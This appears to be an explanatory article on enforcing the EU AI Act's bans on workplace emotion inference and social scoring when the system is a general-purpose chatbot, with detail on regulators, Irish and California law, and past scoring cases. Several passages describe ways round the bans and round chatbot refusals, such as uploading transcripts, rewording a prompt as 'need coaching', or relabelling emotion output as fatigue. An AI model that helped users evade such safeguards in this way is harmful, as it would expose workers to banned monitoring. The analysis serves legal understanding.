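# Enforcing bans on prohibited AI uses when the model is general-purpose

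## What is banned, and why a general-purpose model makes it hard to see

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of AI uses outright, including social scoring and reading people's emotions at work. AI developers add their own bans in the rules their customers accept. Both kinds of ban are hard to enforce on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The same model that drafts letters and writes code can also carry out a banned use, and the request for it may look like ordinary office work.

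The same chatbot request, such as "rate these twenty people from 1 to 10", can serve a lawful use or a banned one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explains how the Commission reads the bans, gives an example of each kind of scoring. In the Commission's view, an online shop may score customers on purchase histories and return rates to decide who gets quicker refunds, but a municipality may not score residents on volunteering, overdue library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day, and then withdraw benefits from those who score low.

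Smaller changes can determine whether the request is banned. A credit agency that rates twenty loan applicants on income and expenses is doing normal credit scoring, but rating them on personal characteristics with no bearing on the loan falls under the ban on social scoring. An insurer may raise a driver's premium because a device in the car recorded speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. If the twenty are companies rather than people, the ban on social scoring mostly does not apply. If they are employees, and the employer wants the chatbot to rate their mood from voice recordings, a different ban applies. Someone at home who rates twenty friends for a quiz team has no duties under the Act.

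None of this has to appear in the prompt. The shop and the municipality can each paste in a table of twenty rows and ask for a number for each row, and the chatbot will return twenty numbers to both. The column headings may give a hint, if the sender left them in. But most of the facts that determine whether the use is banned are outside the conversation: who is asking, where the data came from, and what happens afterwards to the person who got a 2.

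### Article 5 of the AI Act

The bans are in Article 5 of the Act, which in its original form covered eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same sort of harm
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did
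- predicting whether a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
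- identifying people at a distance and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

An amending regulation of July 2026 added child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual deepfakes to the AI Act's prohibitions, effective 2 December 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the new wording.

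For seven of the original eight, Article 5 bans placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it, so the company that sells a system and the organisation that uses it can break the law independently of each other. For the eighth, real-time biometric identification, Article 5 bans only the use.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 to every AI system, whenever it came onto the market. Sources give different dates for the start of enforcement because they refer to different parts of the Act. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide to the bans from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which authorities could enforce them. A 2026 European Commission report on whether to revise the list of bans puts the start of the enforcement rules at 2 August 2026. The provisions on fines took effect in August 2025, which was also the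 deadline for member states to name their authorities. The chapter on how those authorities check AI systems fell under the Act's general start date of August 2026. As of early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action over any of the bans.

Breaking a ban carries the heaviest fine in the Act, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether and how far to fine its own public bodies, so a welfare office that runs a banned scoring scheme may face a much smaller fine than a company would, or none.

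### Practices, not technologies

Article 5 bans practices rather than the underlying technology. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with the Act's chapter on "high-risk" AI, which classifies and regulates systems as such. For example, an employer breaks the law by watching staff with software that infers emotions from their faces. If the employer uses the same software for a genuine safety purpose, the ban does not apply, though the high-risk rules normally will. An inspector could not tell the two uses apart by examining the software. Accordingly, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur states in its guidance page *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 calls for an assessment of each individual case.

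The Act's largest exclusion is for systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission explains that the exclusion depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can benefit from it, while a police force doing ordinary law enforcement cannot. A product sold for both national security and policing stays within the Act, although an intelligence agency may still use it for national security. On that reasoning, the provider of a chatbot on general sale remains bound by Article 5 even if a defence ministry is among its customers, but the ministry's own use for defence is exempt. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, points out that national security can be hard to separate from public security in practice.

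The exclusion for private life is narrow. A person who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes is exempt from the duties of a user, but the company that supplied the system keeps its own duties. Freelancers count as professionals, and the Commission does not accept criminal activity as purely personal. The Act also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. Article 5 still applies to systems released under a free and open-source licence.

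### Who answers for what

The Act separates a model from a system, and Article 5 applies to systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many applications. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is based on such a model and still serves a variety of purposes. OpenAI's GPT models are models in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system. Adding an interface through which people can use the model is usually what makes it a system. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, typically have both a model and an interface, so the Commission considers the existing definitions broad enough to cover them.

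The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. In the European Commission's example, a company that makes a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer. When a caseworker types the request about twenty people as part of the job, the welfare office is the deployer, not the caseworker. An office that builds its own scoring tool and uses it is both provider and deployer.

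Another company often comes between the developer of a general-purpose model and the organisation that uses it. This company, which the Act calls a downstream provider, buys access to the model, adds its own interface, data and instructions, and sells the resulting system to customers such as employers. It is responsible for the system it sells. Three organisations may therefore be involved in producing and using a single score, and the one that trained the model may never have heard of the one that acts on the score.

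### What the Commission expects of providers

Article 5 does not mention general-purpose systems, but the European Commission reads its bans as covering any AI system, whether designed for one purpose or many. Under paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, deployers must not use a system in a banned way or bypass the provider's safeguards. Providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave in a banned way or to be put directly to a banned use. The Commission expects providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, so far as this is feasible and proportionate. It also expects them to exclude banned uses in their terms and to give deployers instructions on proper use and human oversight. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that providers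 have to consider in advance how customers might use a product, even one sold for general use.

A ban in the provider's terms does not excuse the deployer who ignores it. Unforeseeable misuse is not excused either, because the Commission counts any misuse that amounts to a banned practice as "use".

It is uncertain how far the provider's duty would hold up in court. The Commission derives it from Article 5, which bans placing a system on the market as well as using it. But four of the bans (crime prediction, face scraping, emotion inference and biometric sorting) refer to putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", and the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company selling a general chatbot has declared no such purpose. The Commission also accepts that the bans call for a narrow interpretation,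 since they carry the highest fines. However, the words about a specific purpose do not obviously limit the separate ban on placing a system on the market, and a rule limited to declared purposes would reward providers for being vague.

"Reasonably likely" is also vague. Given enough users, somebody will eventually ask a chatbot for a banned rating. If that were enough to meet the test, no one could lawfully sell a chatbot in the EU, so the phrase must require more than a banned use occurring at least once. The Commission gives no figure. Whether a banned use counts as reasonably likely presumably depends largely on whether the provider has taken the feasible and proportionate safeguards.

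The Commission concedes in paragraph 41 that providers can do less about some bans than about others. A chatbot that manipulates users does so through its output, so the provider can test for this and train against it before release. Where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, the provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions in its terms. The Commission's example is a general-purpose system that can infer emotions. Its provider may not know whether a customer is using that function in a workplace, or whether the medical or safety exception applies. A footnote places the last five of the original bans in this group. It leaves out social scoring, which is odd, because a chatbot's provider is no better placed to know what a town hall does with the numbers the chatbot gives it than to know whose voice is on a recording.

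It may be appropriate for a provider to check that customers keep to the restrictions, depending on how it supplies the system and what information it has, but the checks must not become general monitoring of everything deployers do. A provider is firmly expected to act once it learns of a banned use, whether from a report or from its own checks on a platform it runs. How hard it must look for banned uses beforehand is left rather open.

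The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means. But for the sexual deepfake bans of 2026, legislators wrote a test for providers into the Act itself.

### Five places where someone could notice

If the banned part of a use is usually missing from the request, there are five places to look for it: the prompt and output, the account, the application, the contract, and the affected person.

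The provider monitors prompts and outputs, usually with automated filters and only occasionally with human reviewers. These can read the request, any data pasted in with it, and the twenty scores. That may be most of the evidence of manipulation by a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of social scoring, because the text need not show where the data came from or what happens to people with low scores. Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs, so nobody can review them later. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its files and run it on their own machines, where the developer sees none of the prompts.

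The provider can also see from the account who pays, from which country, how much they use the model and at what hours. One list of twenty people means little, but thousands of similar lists from a public authority's account might prompt the provider to ask about them. The provider can see less when the account holder is a downstream provider with hundreds of customers of its own, because all their traffic can arrive under one name. A cloud company may also resell the model, in which case that company, rather than the provider, knows the customer.

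The application is the product or office system that the request comes from. The downstream provider and the deployer can see nearly everything in it that matters for Article 5, including which databases feed the prompt and the rule that any score under 4 triggers an inspection. They also have the most to lose from reporting a banned use. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act, would find its best evidence in the application, but it first needs a reason to look at this particular office.

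The lawyers and sales staff who work on the contract for both sides can see the purpose the customer declared and the uses the provider has ruled out. *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a typical example from OpenAI's help pages for customers, mentions "certain technical safeguards" and says the company expects customers to avoid anything illegal under the Act. A clause like that gives the provider grounds to close an account, but it doesn't show how the customer actually uses the model, and a customer intent on a banned use has little reason to declare it.

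The affected person sees a consequence that nobody at the provider sees, such as a stopped benefit, an inspection or a loan that falls through, but usually doesn't know what caused it. A letter announcing an inspection need not mention a score, let alone a chatbot, and the recipient can't compare notes with the other nineteen without knowing who they are. Anyone with grounds to suspect a banned practice, including the person affected, has a right to complain to a market surveillance authority. Finding the right authority may take some effort. Ireland's draft law divides the bans among several regulators, including the central bank and the data protection commission, and in March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points.

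## Emotion inference at work: how a regulator could catch an employer using a chatbot

A team leader at a call centre with 60 agents suspects that some of them have lost interest in the job. The team leader uploads a week of recorded calls to a general-purpose chatbot and asks which agents sound demotivated, and the chatbot lists eight names. Whether this breaks EU law depends on what the team leader uploaded, whose voices the chatbot assessed and what the call centre does with the names.

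Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans inferring emotions at work. The European Commission's Guidelines break the ban into four conditions, all of which must be met: (1) somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it; (2) the system infers emotions; (3) it does so in a workplace or in education; and (4) the reason is not medical or safety-related. The call centre fairly clearly meets the first and third conditions. "Workplace" includes virtual spaces, so agents who work from home should count. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

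### Recordings of the agents

Uploading the agents' recordings is the clearest breach. The Guidelines give a nearly identical example, a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, repeats it in its list of prohibited practices. Good intentions would not exempt the team leader, since the European Commission also applies the ban to systems that read the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even though these are usually meant to prevent conflict between colleagues.

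The emotions listed in the EU AI Act, which include happiness, sadness, contempt and amusement, are only examples, so the ban could cover "demotivated" even though it is not listed. The European Commission reads "emotion" broadly, to include intentions, and warns employers against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. It also treats inferring students' interest and attention as a breach, which is similar to inferring that a worker lacks motivation.

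An employer could still dispute that the ban applies. Concluding that an agent is angry is emotion recognition, but noticing that she raised her voice or whispered is not. In its analysis of the emotion ban, the Future of Privacy Forum finds the line between emotions and such visible or audible expressions thin, and notes that the Guidelines do not distinguish emotion from mood. Suppose the chatbot reports only that eight agents spoke more slowly and paused for longer than last month, and the team leader draws the conclusion. The employer could claim that the AI system inferred nothing. According to the Guidelines, the ban covers such signs once someone uses them to infer emotions, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a person, rather than the system, makes the inference.

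Asking a chatbot the same question about the same recordings can be lawful. The European Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, provided that the results do not reach the people responsible for HR and cannot affect the agent's assessment, promotion or working relationship. The prompt would not show whether the call centre meets these conditions.

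A footnote in the Guidelines suggests that a system may count as an emotion-inferring system if it is merely capable of inferring emotions when its provider puts it on sale. Taken literally, this would cover any chatbot that can judge a speaker's tone. The European Commission probably does not mean that, since it accepts elsewhere that the provider of a general-purpose system may not know where customers use it to infer emotions.

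### The same calls as text

Suppose the call centre uploads only transcripts of the recordings. Article 5(1)(f) refers to "AI systems to infer emotions" and does not specify what data the inference must come from. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" more narrowly, as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission reads the biometric data requirement into the ban for consistency.

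Biometric data is personal data that technical processing extracts from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, gait, heartbeat or typing rhythm. To count as biometric, the data must be able to identify the person under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but not under the AI Act. An employee's tone of voice therefore counts under the Act even if the chatbot cannot identify the speaker.

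The ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. The Guidelines give the example of a system that infers emotions from text to define the tone of an article, and the Future of Privacy Forum understands them to exclude written text in general. So the team leader could most likely use transcripts instead of recordings to ask the same question about the same agents without breaking the ban. One odd result is that an employer may look for signs of frustration in what an agent types to customers, but not in the way she types it.

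Using transcripts still carries some legal risk, though, because a call transcript, unlike an article, comes from someone's voice. A plain record of the words is probably outside the ban, but a transcript that also marks sighs, long pauses and raised voices is less clearly outside it, because it records some of the agent's vocal behaviour. The biometric condition comes from the European Commission's non-binding reading, and a court could instead follow the ban's own wording, which contains no such condition. If a model accepts audio directly, the team leader may not know whether it named an agent because of her tone or her words.

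This is a serious weakness in the ban. An employer who has read the Guidelines can get much the same eight names from transcripts, and an inspector who finds only the names cannot tell how they were produced. Other rules will eventually fill part of the gap, because the Act classes many systems that monitor workers' performance as high-risk. But the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main duties for such systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, using transcripts this way is mainly a matter for data protection and employment law.

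### Customers' voices and a fatigue alarm

The team leader could ask about customers' emotions instead. The ban protects workers and students, so a call centre may use voice recognition to detect angry or impatient customers, for example to help agents cope with them. It would still have a transparency duty under Article 50(3), which covers systems that detect emotions or categorise people from biometric data, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*.

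But a call recording includes the employee's voice as well as the customer's. The closest example in the Guidelines is a supermarket that uses cameras to spot suspicious customers, which the ban permits if the supermarket ensures that it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* likewise says deployers are expected to prevent a system from detecting workers' emotional states. A call centre would have to separate the two voices before uploading anything, which is easy if the phone system records each speaker on a separate channel but otherwise error-prone.

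An employer could also rank call-centre agents by how angry their customers are at the end of a call. The chatbot would then infer only the customers' emotions, and the wording of the ban does not clearly cover this, even though the agents would bear the consequences.

A fatigue alarm monitors agents' voices and suggests a break to anyone who sounds tired. It needs no exception from the ban, because the Act does not treat physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. The standard example is a system that warns a tired pilot or driver. But a tired agent and a demotivated one may sound alike, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that fatigue can produce expressions that look like emotions. An employer could therefore keep using a tool that infers emotions and label its output as fatigue.

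An employer who admits to inferring emotions but claims a medical or safety exception has a harder case to make. The European Commission limits the medical exception to certified medical devices, and the safety exception to protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Tools for detecting burnout or depression at work remain banned, as is general stress monitoring. Even where an exception applies, the employer must have an explicit need, consider less intrusive means, limit the monitoring in time and scale, and never use the data for anything else. A call centre will rarely be able to show that it meets all these conditions.

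Each of these versions can end in a list of eight agents. To prove a breach, a regulator has to show that the chatbot received the agents' voices, that it produced a conclusion about their emotions, and that the call centre used it for something other than training. The call centre's own records may show all three. The provider's logs might show the first two.

### The AI Office and the national authority

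Two authorities have been responsible for the case since July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive competence over an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT and Claude fit this description. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, such as systems provided by the police and certain systems related to regulated products.

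This competence covers the provider, and a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Recital 31, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that other deployers remain under national supervision. A national authority therefore has to investigate why the team leader asked the question, while the AI Office can investigate why the chatbot answered it.

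Supervision is divided differently if the call centre buys call-analysis software from a small firm that rents its model from a larger one. Because the system and the model come from unrelated companies, national authorities supervise both the software firm and the call centre. The AI Office still supervises the model, but Article 5 applies to systems. The same division applies if the call centre's own IT department builds the tool on a rented model, which makes the call centre both provider and deployer.

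Ireland's national authority for this ban is the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC), which also hears complaints about dismissal, discrimination and other employment rights. Its *WRC Role under EU AI Act* describes the WRC as one of 15 Irish authorities for the Act, with a specific role in supervising systems that infer the emotions of workers or job applicants.

It is unclear whether the WRC can use any enforcement powers yet. The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026), which the Irish parliament passed in July, allows each market surveillance authority to appoint officers with wide powers of inspection. A commencement order from Ireland's Department of Enterprise brought nearly all of the Act into operation on 31 July 2026. But the WRC says on its website that additional legislation will provide its supervision and enforcement powers "in the coming months",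 and Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2026) promised further legislation for the autumn. The powers described below are those the Act gives market surveillance authorities in general.

### Referring the provider to the AI Office

If Irish officials suspect the chatbot's provider as well as the call centre, they can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The request goes through Ireland's single point of contact for the AI Act. It must name the provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions the provider may have infringed and give reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request.

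The AI Office has at most four months to reply that it intends to use its powers or to explain why it will not. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. If the AI Office goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome to the Irish contact point without disclosing confidential information.

The regulation describes the threshold for a referral in two ways. One article requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, while another requires only "reason to suspect" one. The difference could matter to an authority that has a single complaint from an agent and no access to the provider's records.

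After a referral, the WRC has to continue its own investigation of the call centre, because the AI Office has no competence over an unrelated employer. That investigation may concern the same conversation as the referral.

### Complaints and tips

An investigation would most likely begin with a complaint. Under the Irish Act, people can submit a complaint about an infringement to a market surveillance authority or to a new national AI office, which can pass it on to the right authority in Ireland or to the European AI Office. The authority that receives the complaint makes an initial assessment. It can dismiss the complaint as frivolous, vexatious, trivial or made in bad faith, or decide to take no further action.

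But an agent first has to notice something. Her manager might tell her in an appraisal that she has sounded flat since March, or show her a "motivation score" based on more calls than any manager could have listened to. If the team leader only uses the eight names to decide who gets the worst shifts, the agents may never suspect that a chatbot was involved.

The agent would also gain little by complaining. According to the WRC's page, a complaint under the AI Act is meant to enforce the rules across the market and brings the individual no compensation or other remedy. To get either, she would need to bring an ordinary employment case. That case could also reveal the practice, because the WRC accepts that the use of AI may be relevant in such cases. For example, an employer defending a dismissal might produce the list of demotivated agents as evidence.

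A colleague who saw the upload would be a better source than any of the agents on the list. The Irish Act extends whistleblower law to reports of AI Act infringements, so an IT worker or another team leader could report the practice with legal protection.

### Requests, inspections and test purchases

Once an authority is suspicious, it can ask for information. Irish officers can require "any person" to provide information and records about an AI product within their authority's remit, which seems to include the chatbot's provider as well as the employer. But if they ask the call centre a general question about its AI tools, they may only learn the chatbot's name and a harmless purpose, such as summarising calls. A request for the prompts, uploads and appraisal notes from a particular week would reveal far more, but the authority needs a tip to know which week to ask for.

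The AI Office can send companies within its competence either a simple request for information or a formal decision requiring it. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. It must answer a formal decision, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide annual turnover until it does.

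An inspection would reveal the most about the call centre. Irish officers may enter business premises where they reasonably suspect that a relevant AI product is located or operated, or that someone keeps records about one. They can enter without suspecting a breach, but they must suspect one to take products or records away. They can search and copy records, use the computers and demand passwords. If the team leader's chat history still exists, it could show the recordings, the question and the eight names together. If the team leader works from home, the officers would need the occupier's consent or a court warrant to enter, which could delay them.

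So many offices use chatbots that a regulator will usually find it harder to choose which one to visit than to meet the legal threshold for entry.

Regulators can make a test purchase without waiting for a complaint. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, allows authorities to acquire products under a cover identity. The AI Office has the same power for the systems it supervises, and the Irish Act also gives it to national officers. An officer could pose as a call-centre manager, open an account, upload invented calls and ask the chatbot who sounds demotivated. She could then repeat the request with the speakers labelled as customers, or with transcripts in place of recordings, to see whether the answers change.

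This would be good evidence about a provider's safeguards. It would also work well against a firm that advertises a product to measure agents' motivation, since the advertisement gives the officer a reason to choose that product. But it would not show what any real call centre does.

### Access to systems and orders to keep data

Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can also order companies within its competence to give access to their AI systems and explain them. This would help it find out whether a chatbot refuses to answer questions about workers' emotions and what the provider's filters screen for. It would also need access to the conversations to find the call centre.

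The AI Office can order a provider to keep all the data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. The order cannot recover anything the provider has already deleted or, under zero data retention, never stored, so the Office has to suspect a breach while the evidence still exists. It cannot send the same order to a call centre unrelated to the provider. Irish officers have a roughly equivalent power to secure records and computers on the premises for later inspection.

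Even if the provider's logs contain the team leader's request, the evidence may not reach the WRC. If the AI Office appoints outside experts to help it monitor a provider, it must share their findings with the relevant national authorities. But progress reports on a referral must leave out confidential information, and a customer's uploaded calls may well be confidential. An Irish officer might do better to ask the provider directly, if a request for information from "any person" can cover a provider.

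### Stopping the use

If the officers find the recordings and the list, they can serve a prohibition notice, which requires only reasonable suspicion of an Article 5 infringement. The notice can take effect as soon as the employer receives it, and an appeal does not suspend it unless a court decides otherwise.

The Irish Act seems to have been written for a different kind of offender. The main orders in a prohibition notice are to keep the product off the market, withdraw it, recall it or destroy it. None of these makes much sense for a general-purpose chatbot that one call centre has misused. The officers would have to rely on a further clause that lets them direct "measures to be taken to remedy any infringement", such as deleting the results and ending the analysis.

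For a call centre that analyses its customers' voices without telling them, the officers would use a contravention notice instead. Contravention notices cover the transparency duties in Article 50 but not the bans in Article 5. The employer has 14 working days to appeal, compared with seven for a prohibition notice, and the contravention notice does not take effect until that period has passed or a court has confirmed it.

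### Budapest Bank

By early 2026, no authority was known to have announced an enforcement action under Article 5 of the AI Act, so the most useful precedent predates the Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000 at the time, for using AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls. The software looked for keywords and signs of the speaker's emotional state, and ranked the calls so that staff could decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back.

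The authority fined the bank under the GDPR. The bank had relied on its "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data without consent, but the authority found that it had not properly weighed those interests against the rights of the people on the calls. The bank had also failed to tell customers about the voice analysis or give them a proper chance to object. Its own impact assessment had classed the processing as high-risk, which shows that an employer's internal documents can be useful evidence once an authority obtains them.

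The same system would not necessarily break Article 5 today, because the ban on inferring emotions at work does not cover its analysis of customers. The GDPR applies to customers and agents alike, whether the software analyses voices or transcripts. A data protection authority may therefore be a greater threat than a market surveillance authority to a call centre that has switched to transcripts.

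### California's AB 1883

California has banned emotion inference at work in different terms. The governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 1883* (2026), has the final text. It sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule, explained in the law firm alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

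Under AB 1883, an employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool with AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in an employee's nervous system. The ban on emotion inference does not require the use of biometric data, and the definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications. A Californian call centre therefore probably could not avoid the ban by analysing transcripts instead of recordings.

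Whether a chatbot counts as a surveillance tool is less certain. The definition covers any system or application that "collects or facilitates the collection of" employee data by means other than a person's direct observation. In the call centre, the phone system collects the calls and the chatbot only analyses them. A court might treat the two as parts of one tool, but the employer could argue that it bought a writing assistant and only incidentally asked it about some files. A company with purpose-built monitoring software would have a much harder time arguing this.

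In other respects the law is narrower than the European ban. It protects employees but not job applicants, and it exempts certain aviation, defence and space work. It also allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", whereas the European Commission insists on strict necessity. Unlike Article 5, it binds only employers, so California's enforcers cannot use it to ask a chatbot's provider about its safeguards.

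The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the law, but neither has to. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that an earlier draft required the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law and allowed employees to sue, but legislators removed both provisions. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, so their role is somewhat unclear.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*, written before the governor signed the bill, warns that penalties could add up if enforcers count violations per employee, per use or per incident. If a call centre uploaded the calls of 60 agents once, the maximum would be $500 if the upload counted as one violation, or $30,000 if each agent counted separately. If it uploaded their calls every week for a year, the maximum counted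 per agent would be $1.56 million. The enforcers may also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court. They would still have to find out about the uploads, which the law does not require employers to disclose to anyone.

### Limits built into the product

A provider can reduce the need for regulators to catch employers by preventing the analysis itself. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that Azure Face, its service for analysing faces in images, would stop inferring emotional states. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had another year. Microsoft cited privacy concerns and the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are. The EU's legislators later gave similar reasons for their ban, saying that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations and that systems that try to read emotions are unreliable.

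Azure Face had a separate emotion function, which Microsoft could switch off. A general-purpose model that understands speech has no directly comparable function, because the ability to recognise a flat or irritated voice can come with understanding how people talk. Its provider has to train the model to refuse certain questions, filter them, or rely on a rule for customers, such as OpenAI's ban on inferring emotions at work.

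It is hard to make a chatbot refuse only prohibited requests. If it declines every question about a speaker's tone, it also refuses the call centre that wants to help agents with angry customers and the drama student who wants to know whether she sounds convincing. If it declines only when the user mentions employees, the team leader can leave that word out, or ask which speakers "need coaching". If the team leader uploads transcripts, the provider has to decide whether to refuse a use that the European Commission's reading of the ban allows.

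Many team leaders have presumably never heard of Article 5(1)(f). If the chatbot refuses and explains why in one line, that may do more to stop them than the remote prospect of an inspection.

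## Social scoring: how earlier scoring systems came to light

EU legislators had China in mind when they banned social scoring. In 2014 the Chinese government announced a Social Credit System that was meant to rate every citizen on good behaviour. But Genicot points out in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that public and private bodies in Europe score people too. Campaigners, journalists and judges have examined several of these systems closely. All were purpose-built, and no court has ruled that any broke Article 5. They are useful here because their critics had documents to work from, and many of those documents would not exist if a town office asked a chatbot to do the scoring.

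### The test in Article 5(1)(c)

Most parts of the test are easy to meet. The first requires that people be evaluated or classified "over a certain period of time". The European Commission takes this to mean that the data must span a period, so a one-off rating based on a single narrow context falls outside the ban. It gives the example of a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors supply data over a period to a system that estimates which migrants might abscond. A single chatbot prompt could also qualify if it contains records going back two years.

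The evaluation must be based on social behaviour, such as volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, or on personal characteristics, such as income, address, health, household members and type of car. These characteristics count whether they are known, inferred or predicted. A benefit claimant's file almost certainly contains some of this information.

The result must be a score, which can be a number, a ranking or a label such as "high risk". Passengers' star ratings of a driver do not count unless an AI system combines them with other data to evaluate the driver.

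The score must then lead to unfavourable or detrimental treatment. Singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection counts as "unfavourable", even if the inspector finds nothing and the person loses nothing. Rewards can also count, since giving some families priority for housing pushes others down the list. The score need not be the only cause of the treatment, but the AI output must play a "sufficiently important role". An organisation that buys its scores from another company is not exempt.

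The last condition is usually decisive. The treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

### Which data a welfare office may use

The Commission's Guidelines allow a welfare agency to estimate the risk of fraud from data that it lawfully collected and that is relevant to allocating the benefit, but not from the nationality of a claimant's spouse, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. They allow a labour agency that scores unemployed people for state support to consider age and education, but not marital status, chronic illness or addiction. The Commission compares this second example to a Polish system for profiling the unemployed, which the authorities abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

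A scoring scheme that uses relevant data is still banned if its consequences are too harsh. One example of a banned practice is an agency that profiles families to find children at risk and removes children after minor lapses such as a missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine. Another is a tax authority that sorts parents into fraud categories based on low income and dual nationality, then stops their childcare benefit and demands repayment. The second example closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

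The line is not always clear. Refugee camps appear among the lawful examples too, because an authority may use data on how people behaved in a camp to decide on resettlement or employment, if it follows migration law and treats them proportionately. "Relevant" could also mean two things. Suppose a statistical model shows that claimants without internet access commit slightly more fraud. Internet access is then relevant in that it helps to predict fraud, but the Commission still treats it as unrelated. Its phrase "no apparent connection" suggests that a correlation is not enough and that there must be a reason an ordinary person could understand.

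Ordinary credit scoring is lawful for the same reason, if the lender follows the consumer protection rules on which data it may use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive forbids lenders to take data from social networks for this purpose. Lawful credit scoring still counts as high-risk under the Act. A life insurer violates the ban if it obtains unrelated spending data from a bank and uses it to set premiums.

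If a market surveillance authority investigates, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer to show that the scoring is legitimate. They have to explain how the system works, where the data came from and why the treatment is proportionate.

### SyRI in the Netherlands

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government tool for finding benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It linked files from municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and other bodies, compared them with a risk model and produced "risk reports" on people worth investigating. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020), one warning sign was low water use. This might mean that a claimant receiving the higher benefit for single people was really living with someone at another address, or that the meter was broken.

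SyRI's existence was a matter of public record. Parliament gave it a legal basis from January 2014, a decree listed the 17 categories of data it could use, and the ministry had to announce each project in the Government Gazette. The method was already in use before the law took effect. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020) recounts that officials used SyRI or its precursors in 22 neighbourhood and other anti-fraud projects between 2008 and 2014. An earlier project, in 2005, used water companies' records to check welfare claimants' living situations in 65 municipalities.

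The government kept the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret. It did not have to tell residents that it had analysed them or filed a risk report on them. They could ask to see a register of risk reports, but few people would think to ask.

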